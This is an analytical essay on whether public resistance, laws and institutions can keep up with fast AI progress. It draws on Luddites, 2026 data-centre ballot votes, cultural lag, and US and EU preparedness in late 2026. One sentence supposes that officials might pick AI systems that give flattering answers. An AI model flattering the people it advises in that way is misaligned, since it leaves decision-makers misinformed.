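Jedlička argues that people don't accept disruptive technology quietly, and his main historical evidence is two waves of machine-breaking. The Luddites were textile workers who attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička mentions power looms, but the attacks began in Nottinghamshire with stocking frames, which employers were using to make cheap, poor-quality hosiery. The government sent thousands of soldiers and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, while textile production continued to mechanise.

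The Swing Riots began in 1830 among farm labourers in southern England, who relied on threshing grain by hand for winter work. They smashed threshing machines, and some set fire to barns and haystacks. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

Jedlička says the direct effects of both movements were often short-lived. This may be too pessimistic for the Swing Riots. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the same scale.

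A likely reason is that threshing machines saved farmers little while labour was so cheap. Suppose a machine saves a farmer £10 a year, and he thinks it creates a 5 per cent risk of a fire that would cost him £300. The expected loss is £15, so he is better off without the machine. A mill owner who saves £1,000 a year would accept the same risk and hire guards. Resistance is therefore more likely to redirect a technology when the people who decide whether to use it have little to gain. Many companies expect to gain a great deal from AI, so their position is closer to the mill owner's.

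In both cases the workers were reacting to machines already in use, so neither is a social singularity. The cases show that workers may revolt, which Kulveit and colleagues say little about, but also that a revolt can leave the technology's course almost unchanged.

### Why resistance might come too late

Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people will notice what is happening and still doubt that they will stop it. A company that refuses to use AI may lose customers to one that uses it, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Even if everyone preferred a slower transition, each might still have a reason not to slow down alone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider limits on AI stopgaps that last only while the people who want them have enough power to enforce them.

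Past movements also had power because somebody needed their members. Strikes work when employers can't replace the strikers, and the march in Leipzig in October 1989 went ahead because the police didn't shoot. A government with AI-run surveillance and security forces could prevent unrest without relying on officers to obey. Jedlička mentions this part of the argument but thinks it gets too little attention to count as a theory of conflict.

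However, workers' power need not fall steadily as machines take over their work. If a port still needs 20 crane technicians to operate, those 20 can close it as effectively as 1,000 dockers once could. Their bargaining power may even increase as their numbers fall, until a machine can do their job too. But 20 well-paid technicians might use that power for themselves rather than for the 980 people who have already left.

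Expectations about AI can also weaken resistance to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people invest less in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. Like a protester, a student who drops out of a seven-year medical course for this reason is acting on a belief about future AI, but the student's choice makes society more dependent on it.

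This is a good answer to the claim that resistance makes drift implausible, but a weaker argument that resistance must fail, because it relies on conditions that would arise late in the process, such as security forces that don't need people. Until then, people can still strike, vote and refuse to cooperate. Jedlička concedes that gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If people had lost most of their economic importance by then, the unrest might come too late to work.

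### What voters changed in November 2026

The American midterm elections gave people a chance to act while they still had the power to do so. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings for very large industrial projects.

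Some of the ballot measures on data centres were strict. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that more than three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

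These votes redirected construction, but probably not AI development as a whole. Many measures were milder, such as a 25-megawatt limit on electrical demand or a 180-day pause. Such a limit blocks a 100-megawatt data centre, but a company could build four smaller ones in four towns. State law often protects projects that already have approval. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are likely to become more valuable because they will face fewer new competitors, so some of the companies that voters wanted to restrain may profit from the limits.

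Construction can also move elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which opposes a national ban, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia. Companies plan such projects long in advance, so one announcement is weak evidence that the votes drove investment abroad. But a company that can't build in one town can look for another, so losing a site delays a project but doesn't necessarily stop it.

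Few voters seem to have been thinking about superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, though people can distrust AI without expecting superintelligence. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organiser in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres on almost every doorstep.

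The wider election result is even harder to attribute to AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were not the most crucial issue, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. In a separate analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' victory largely to inflation, the state of the economy and disapproval of President Trump. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology, but this correlation doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

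The AI industry had organised too. *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison) describes how technology investors raised hundreds of millions of dollars to elect candidates who wanted looser regulation. The two largest networks of AI super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums), one of which favoured stricter rules, put $50.7 million into the primaries but then spent little on the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) takes these figures from The Intercept, which linked the drop in spending to public hostility to AI.

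Public opinion therefore seems to have changed how the industry campaigned, but not how it built AI. The political spending also continued. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that a new committee linked to one of the networks spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator's losing campaign in South Carolina.

After the election, Democrats in Congress promised to act. Greg Casar, who leads the party's progressives in the House of Representatives, called the result an early tremor of a larger political earthquake over AI. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. The bill comes much closer to a social singularity than a vote about water or electricity,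 because it is meant to prevent superintelligence before it exists. But in November it was still not law, and to become law it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump had promised to make America the world's AI capital.

The local votes are evidence against a smooth, unopposed drift, but data centres are easier to oppose than most uses of AI. A data centre has an address, uses water and needs planning permission, so its neighbours know what to oppose and where to vote. None of the votes was about whether an insurer should let AI settle claims or a ministry should let it draft regulations. People could block every data centre they oppose and still lose influence in the ways that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

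### A warning from inside Meta

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said on X that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude system. Mathematicians have tried to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers for more than 160 years. Common Dreams reported that nobody had yet verified the proof.

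ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports Wang's argument that AI would soon be able to automate AI research because it demands less intellectual ability than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Even if the proof is correct, this conclusion doesn't follow directly. Wang himself said gaps remained, including experimentation, specialist know-how and what he called plumbing.

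Wang also criticised the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as lazy thinking. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In Jedlička's terms, Wang was trying to make a self-defeating prediction, describing a future in which people lose control so that they would act to avoid it.

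Politicians and campaigners used the post to support demands they were already making. Sanders called for a national halt to data-centre construction and a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress could not wait until 2027. The day before, protesters in London had held a March Against AI Extinction. But Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it.

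Wang replied the next day that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had joined other companies in a voluntary safety accord, which NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) dates to September. Both steps came before his warning, so the warning can't have caused them. He announced no new restriction on Meta's research.

His remaining example was a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for all AI laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for AI that improves itself. That would redirect development if companies did it, but reducing the share used for self-improvement might have less effect than it seems to if total computing power grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for self-improvement. If it triples its total to 300 and cuts the share to 20 per cent, self-improvement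 gets 60 units.

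## Why do institutions fall behind fast technical change?

People who want to slow or redirect AI mostly depend on legislatures, courts and regulators. These institutions have often acted decades late, even when technology changed much more slowly than AI does now.

### Fifty years without accident pay

The sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" in a 1922 book. He argued that machines, buildings and goods usually change before the laws, customs and institutions people use to live with them. In between, people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist. *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* (Kim and Solovey, 2022) connects Ogburn's views on unemployment caused by machines with cultural lag.

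Ogburn tested his theory of cultural lag on industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked on farms or in small workshops, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been careless. Factories and railways made accidents common, but injured workers still had to sue for compensation. An employer could usually win by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been partly to blame, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake.

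The remedy was workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit. Ogburn judged that the country began to need it sometime between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states adopted it only around 1915, about half a century later. He roughly estimated, by applying later accident rates to earlier years, that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

The idea was already available, since Germany had a workers' compensation scheme by 1884. American courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Once a few states had laws that lasted, most others followed quickly, and 40 of the 48 states had such laws in force by 1920. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before the first lasting law.

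Ogburn thought the main obstacles were political and practical. Workers suffered the injuries, but legislatures also answered to employers, who would have to pay. Most state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions. An old policy can also survive in one field because it still works in others. Ogburn thought Americans went on clearing forests for at least 25 years after they should have begun conserving them. He suggested that quick exploitation still made sense in much of the rest of business.

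*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics called the concept of cultural lag subjective, and argues that it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Ogburn, for example, had no count of early industrial accidents, so he inferred from the growth of industry when workers' compensation became necessary. Someone who chose 1890 instead would get a lag of 25 years, and an employer might deny that there was any lag. Any claim that the law lags behind AI likewise depends on a view of what the law ought to do.

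Lags can also pile up. *William Fielding Ogburn* points out that when technology changes continually, new lags appear as old ones end. If one new technology a year needs a law, and each law takes five years, lawmakers have about five unsolved problems at any time. If technologies arrive ten times as often and each law still takes five years, they have about fifty.

### Too early to know, too late to change

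Lawmakers who act early to avoid a lag may not know what to do. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. In Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), Evgeny Morozov describes this "Collingridge dilemma" as a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence it easily.

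Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the dependence on oil. Decades later the problems were obvious, but so much else relied on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too. The same could happen with AI. A bank that uses one system for customer service, fraud checks and record-keeping can't easily remove it after discovering a fault, because it would have to rebuild all three.

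Collingridge's solution was to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Genus and Stirling find that researchers often cite his dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his argument. Croy (1996) does engage with it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, and objects that flexibility costs money and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or whether it was worth doing.

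Croy also argues that the dilemma leaves out the middle ground, because people can often predict some of a technology's effects. The consequences of electric cars were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908. He advises developing several versions of a new technology, including some that are easy to change, and narrowing the choice as knowledge improves. AI is in this middle ground too, since nobody can list all its effects but lawmakers can expect some, such as fraud, job losses and attacks on computer systems.

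Faster adoption could shorten the time between when a technology's harms become clear and when firms depend on it. Suppose the harms become clear after three years and firms depend on the technology after five. Lawmakers then have two years to act. If firms depend on it after one year, it may become difficult to regulate before anyone sees the harm. Some harms would appear sooner because more people would be using the technology, but others would take just as long to appear, such as the effects of an AI companion on a child over ten years.

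### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of speed by asking readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

| Event | In the compressed decade |
|---|---|
| From the discovery of nuclear fission to the first atomic test | About 200 days |
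| From the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima | Three months |
| The Second World War | About seven months |
| Founding of the UN, IMF, World Bank, NATO and the EU's forerunner | Less than eight months |
| First people on the Moon | Mid-1929 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 31 hours, in late 1928 |

Nuclear close calls would average more than one a year. During the missile crisis, President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have less than an hour to talk the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

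The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. At the start, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike on Cuba, but on the seventh day he announced a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the group would have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

Speed alone would not have caused this. If people had also thought, talked and travelled ten times as fast, Kennedy could have done 13 days' worth of thinking in 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if everything accelerated equally, the same history would happen sooner. They therefore offer a second version, in which technology develops at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, so they have a tenth of the usual time to understand new inventions, argue about them and agree on rules.

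The damage comes from technology changing faster than institutions can adapt. Societies usually learn to govern a technology by trying an approach, seeing it fail and correcting it, sometimes over a lifetime. If the technology changes several times before the first correction, lawmakers end up correcting an outdated problem.

Even so, the 31-hour crisis shouldn't be taken literally. It might still have taken days, because faster research alone would not have moved Soviet ships across the Atlantic in a few hours. A more realistic danger is that crises would come closer together. After the real crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to agree on a direct line between their leaders. With more than one close call a year, the next could easily have come before the line was ready.

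Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) go further in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, arguing that societies have survived with inconsistent values and poorly matched systems of government because they had room for error, which AGI would remove. That is too strong as a general rule. The delay over workers' compensation was deadly but did not threaten the American state, and many delays over AI would probably be similar. Their claim is more convincing for weapons, where a society might not recover from a single mistake.

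### Six doublings in two years

A simple calculation shows how much can change while lawmakers work. If an AI capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *m* months, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(m ÷ d)

before the law takes effect. With a doubling time of four months, a two-year process spans six doublings, so the capability grows 64-fold. The table also includes METR's older seven-month doubling time for task length.

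| Time to make a rule | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 2 years | 4× | 11× | 64× |
| 5 years | 32× | 380× | 33,000× |

Suppose lawmakers take two years to put in place a rule for AI systems that can complete tasks that take a person eight hours. If this task length doubles every four months, systems will be able to handle tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by the time the rule takes effect. If lawmakers took one year instead, task length would grow eightfold rather than 64-fold, so even modest time savings are valuable.

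Much of the delay comes from schedules that don't depend on technology. Politicians serve fixed terms, and treaties can take years to negotiate. A court usually can't rule until somebody has suffered harm and brought a case, and appeals can follow. Ogburn noted that under the old American accident laws, only 53 per cent of injured workers who received compensation in Illinois got it within two years.

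But a 64-fold gain in capability can have a much smaller effect on society. Suppose tasks of up to eight hours make up 60 per cent of an office's work, and tasks of up to 512 hours make up 95 per cent. Moving from eight-hour to 512-hour tasks then raises the share of work AI could do by a little over half, and the firm still has to adopt it. The effect can also be larger than the capability figures suggest. An amateur may get little use from a system that can do nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack, but a slightly better system can do the whole attack.

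The calculation also matters less for rules that don't depend on a particular level of ability. A law that makes companies pay for damage caused by their AI could apply to a system 64 times as capable with the same wording. Rules that list specific models, tests or amounts of computing power go out of date much sooner.

### Taxes, experts and rivals

Governments that tax wages more heavily than other income could lose revenue just as more people needed help. The table shows an invented economy with a 30 per cent tax on wages and a 15 per cent tax on everything else.

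| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 480 |
| Other income | 400 | 620 |
| National income | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 144 |
| Tax on other income | 60 | 93 |
| Total tax | 240 | 237 |

National income rises by 10 per cent, but tax revenue falls slightly, by 3. If unemployment benefits also cost 20 more, the government is 23 worse off. It could raise the tax on other income, but that requires a new law, which would face the same delays as any other.

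American states had a similar problem in the nineteenth century. They relied on a general property tax, which worked when most wealth was land, buildings and livestock that an assessor could see. As industry grew, more wealth took the form of shares and bonds, which owners could easily hide. In Cincinnati, the assessed value of land and buildings rose from $66 million in 1866 to $144 million in 1892, while the assessed value of all other property fell from $67 million to $45 million. Ogburn wrote that practically no state had abandoned the tax even by the early 1920s.

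Much of the expertise that regulators need is inside the companies that build advanced AI. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Government hiring rules also often exclude skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on company figures that it can't easily check, such as Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI had automated.

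A country that can act in time may still choose not to, because it fears falling behind. If two countries start level and one pauses for a year while the other's systems double in capability every four months, the second country's systems will end the year eight times as capable as the first's. Countries that take more risks may also grow faster and gain influence, which pressures careful countries to lower their standards.

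An agreement could remove this pressure, but delay makes one harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, a country may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once a country has won, it has little reason to share power. Governments that wait for certainty about superintelligence may therefore miss the best time to agree.

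### Laws made in a day

Governments can also act quickly. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, during a wave of bank failures. On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which he signed the same evening, and banks began to reopen four days later. In 2020, governments approved pandemic relief within weeks. These cases suggest that governments could also act on AI in less than two years if they chose to.

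Institutions are not always slow. Congress passed the emergency banking law of 1933 after a short debate in which most members hadn't seen the text. It could do so because the danger was obvious to everyone and officials from the previous administration had already drafted much of the law. AI might cause a similar emergency, for example through a large cyberattack. It might also harm one occupation after another, with no single day on which a legislature had to act. Workplace accidents killed people for decades without causing an emergency, because the deaths came a few at a time and mostly in families with little political influence.

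Emergency decisions are also more likely to be wrong. Lawmakers who can't yet see a technology's effects may ban something useful or protect a dangerous company, and the rule may be hard to repeal. Robert Kennedy's remark about the missile crisis applies here too, because the extra days gave the president time to reject his first idea.

### Could AI speed up government?

AI could help governments keep up by drafting laws, forecasting their effects and explaining technical evidence to politicians. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI negotiators could find agreements between rivals. Two governments could each give confidential information to the same AI system, which would propose a deal and then erase the information.

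How much AI would help lawmakers keep up depends on which parts of the process take the most time. Suppose a two-year process consists of six months of research and drafting and 18 months of consultation, bargaining and votes. If AI makes the first part instantaneous, a capability that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold before the law takes effect, instead of 64-fold. If AI also halves the second part, the capability grows less than fivefold. To keep the growth to a single doubling, the whole process would have to take four months.

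AI could become good enough to distort public debate before it is good enough to help anyone control the distortion. Officials might also lack permission to use the best systems, or might ignore advice they dislike. They could choose systems that give flattering answers, much as leaders now often choose advisers for their loyalty.

Some of the remaining delay has a purpose. Consultations let people object, elections let them remove a government, and appeals let courts correct mistakes. A government could save more time by letting AI make these decisions too. Its laws might then keep pace with technology, but its citizens would have less say in them, the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

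## How prepared were governments and companies in late 2026?

By late 2026, Europe and several American states had laws on how companies build and use AI. Governments had much less in place for people who might lose their income to AI. The main agreement between the American government and AI companies was voluntary.

| Area | What existed | What was binding | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
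| Jobs and income | Warnings, research and older benefit schemes | Ordinary unemployment insurance | Lasting support for people whose occupations disappear |
| Public revenue | Warnings about lost wage taxes | Existing tax laws | A replacement for that revenue |
| Financial stability | Scenarios and risk surveys | Existing bank supervision | Proven safeguards against very fast bank runs |
| AI safety | EU and state laws, and a White House accord | The laws, but not the accord | A comprehensive American or British law |
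| Relations between rivals | A US-China channel | No limits on AI | An agreement to slow down together |
| Company restraint | Temporary pauses and safety policies | Only what the laws require | A general duty to pause |

### Four sentences from the economists

On 13 July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement calling for urgent preparation. Their announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. A Reuters story that morning, BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), reported 15 laureates. Two days later, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

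The statement is four sentences long. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. The statement mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possibilities. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people, but does not propose a particular tax, benefit or law.

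This vagueness helped people with very different views to sign. Axios mentions Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Daron Acemoglu also signed, though he and Cowen had both predicted that AI would add little to growth. Economists could sign without expecting a sudden boom, as long as they thought the possibility was serious enough to prepare for. The signatures are good evidence that many economists wanted more preparation, but weak evidence about how fast the economy will change.

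Fortune (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists were flying blind on AI. Cunningham himself compared the situation to driving in fog.

Some signatories worked for AI companies, including OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. They know the technology well, but their employers benefit when people believe AI will be extremely powerful. A general call for new institutions also costs those companies less than a specific tax would. These company interests can't explain why Cowen or Acemoglu signed.

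### A "slow-moving tsunami"

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to and advises its 191 member countries, but it can't pass laws for them. At its annual meetings in Bangkok in October, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's effect on jobs and taxes a "slow-moving tsunami" and urged policymakers to act immediately, according to The Irish Times' *IMF chief alarmed at ‘slow-moving tsunami’ of AI for jobs, taxes* (2026). Later that week, she warned that AI's risks might exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that she favoured a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments.

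Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point to global growth each year over the next decade, and that it had not yet had any apparent effect on the job market. About 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI might improve, downgrade or eliminate them. These figures therefore don't predict how many people will lose their jobs.

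Demand for workers had already fallen by about 10 per cent in the most exposed occupations in the Asia-Pacific region, according to IMF research that Georgieva cites. This can happen without total employment changing. If those occupations made up a fifth of all jobs, a 2.5 per cent rise in the rest would offset a 10 per cent fall. People who had trained for the shrinking occupations would still be worse off.

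Officials at the meetings disagreed about who was most at risk from AI. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said demand for graduates seeking their first job was falling. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, was not convinced that AI would destroy entry-level jobs and expected much of the disruption to occur in advanced economies, according to The Business Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*. Banga was concerned mainly with poorer countries, where he wanted simpler AI to help farmers, so he and Tharman were partly discussing different labour markets.

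### Benefits and taxes designed for other problems

American unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's former pay for up to 26 weeks in most states. People generally need a record of recent earnings to qualify, so a graduate who can't find a first job usually gets nothing. Yet officials see some of the earliest signs of trouble in the hiring of young people.

The time limit also makes the insurance less useful to people who need to retrain. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week receives 40 per cent of that for 26 weeks, or $10,400. If it takes 18 months to train for a new occupation and find work, the lost wages come to $78,000, and the insurance replaces about 13 per cent of them. The system works much better for someone who is back at work in two months.

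During the pandemic, Congress temporarily extended payments to self-employed people and others who wouldn't normally qualify. Those programmes ended in 2021, and the permanent rules remained largely unchanged. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, was still calling for investment in new jobs, training and help for people changing occupation, according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*.

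Tax systems were no better prepared. Georgieva worried in Bangkok that income would move from workers to owners of capital while governments still relied on wages for most of their revenue. American federal law also gives employers a reason to speed up that move. A company that pays someone $100,000 owes another $7,650 in payroll tax, but owes none on $100,000 worth of computers. A 2025 tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. The deduction encourages investment, which can raise wages, but it doesn't replace the tax revenue lost if automation reduces wages.

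Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI with the opening of trade to China and other developing countries, which brought large overall gains while many workers lost their livelihoods. Broadband Breakfast's *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026) reports his warning that people would turn against AI if governments had no system to help those who lost out. Lasting damage to American factory towns after 2000 supports his point about losses.

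### What the Federal Reserve was preparing for

Barr's assessment changed little during the year. In February he said the economy was closest to a scenario in which AI gradually made workers more productive without mass layoffs, but that policymakers also had to prepare for much worse, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr outlines AI risks to finance, labor market*. He cited a study in which only 17 per cent of firms used AI.

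Barr returned to the subject at Yale University on 12 November, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). He said AI had still displaced relatively few workers, but society should be ready for "serious short-term disruptions" in the labour market (Prokerala, *US*, 2026). CursDeGuvernare, a Romanian news site that drew on Reuters, notes that he was not making a forecast.

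Barr urged early preparation because jobs might change quickly. Workers would find it hard to adjust to rapid change, while slower adoption would allow a more orderly transition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. He expected AI to replace people fastest in tasks with clear rules and predictable results.

Four days later, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh described three scenarios that the Fed's staff had begun to model. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy* covers them in detail. The last column of the table adds what lower interest rates, the central bank's most familiar tool, could do in each scenario.

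| Scenario | Growth | Jobs | Effect of lower interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared boom | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment | Little need for them |
| Disruptive boom | Higher | Unemployment rises as automation displaces workers | More spending, but no new skills |
| Investment bust | The economy slows | Unemployment rises more noticeably | More spending and investment |

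The disruptive boom would be the hardest for a central bank to deal with. If bookkeepers lost their jobs while builders couldn't find enough electricians, cheaper loans would lead to more building and more vacancies for electricians. The bookkeepers would still need training, which Congress and the states would have to pay for because the Federal Reserve doesn't provide it.

In the third scenario, AI disappoints investors after companies have spent heavily on it and expected profits have pushed up share prices. Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?* quotes Warsh's warning that falling share prices could slow the economy and raise unemployment. The economy would eventually recover, but without the expected productivity gains. Preparing for superhuman AI therefore includes preparing for it to arrive late or earn too little to repay what its builders have borrowed.

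Cutting interest rates could help in such a bust, but perhaps less than in the past. The Federal Reserve cut rates by five percentage points or more in response to the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007. Its main rate stood between 3.75 and 4 per cent after a rise in September, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. It was widely expected to raise rates again in December, partly because the AI boom was adding to demand before it added much to what the economy could produce. Higher rates would leave more room for later cuts, but would also make data centres more expensive to finance.

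Warsh stressed that the scenarios were illustrations rather than forecasts. He spoke of contingency planning, but said the conference's aim was to ask the right questions. A contingency plan also requires officials to decide what they will do if a scenario happens, and who will do it.

The conference was part of the work of a task force that Warsh had set up to study productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names the task force's leaders as Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive, and the economist Charles Jones, who was on leave at Anthropic. All three had professional ties to companies with a stake in AI. They can offer knowledge that officials lack, and they don't necessarily agree, since Jones's research on weak links is among the best reasons to expect slow growth. But a central bank also needs advice from people whose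 employers or investments have no stake in AI.

### Banks at machine speed

The Federal Reserve had more direct powers over banks than over jobs. Of the people surveyed for its November financial stability report, 87 per cent named AI as a significant risk, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. They worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI companies earned less than expected.

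Barr added that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run. A bank might also be unable to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent to move money. Even without such agents, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. Deposit insurance reduces the danger because most households have no reason to withdraw insured money, but businesses often hold far more than the $250,000 limit.

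Georgieva describes a further weakness in how AI companies finance themselves. Large technology companies invest in AI laboratories, which use the money to rent data centres from the same companies. If a technology company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the company's computers, the money comes back as sales and business looks strong. If the laboratory then fails, the company loses both its investment and a major customer. Georgieva notes that the share of investment-grade bonds issued by the largest data-centre companies rose from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years, so the losses could spread to people who never chose to invest in AI.

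### Laws that bind and agreements that don't

The European Union has the broadest powers over AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies to document general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

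The EU's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, are further behind. The EU postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. If AI capabilities double every four months, they will grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay. The Commission can already act against the developer of a dangerous model, but an employer who uses the model to sort job applications doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

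The extra time may have been useful. Companies need detailed technical standards to know what the high-risk rules require, and those standards were late. Enforcing the rules without them might have created a lot of paperwork while doing little to improve safety.

In the United States, states acted before Congress did.

| State | Start date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
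| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Employers avoid discriminatory AI and tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's limit is 72 hours. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The duty to publish a safety plan may influence such a company more than the fine, because customers, journalists and employees can compare the plan with what the company does.

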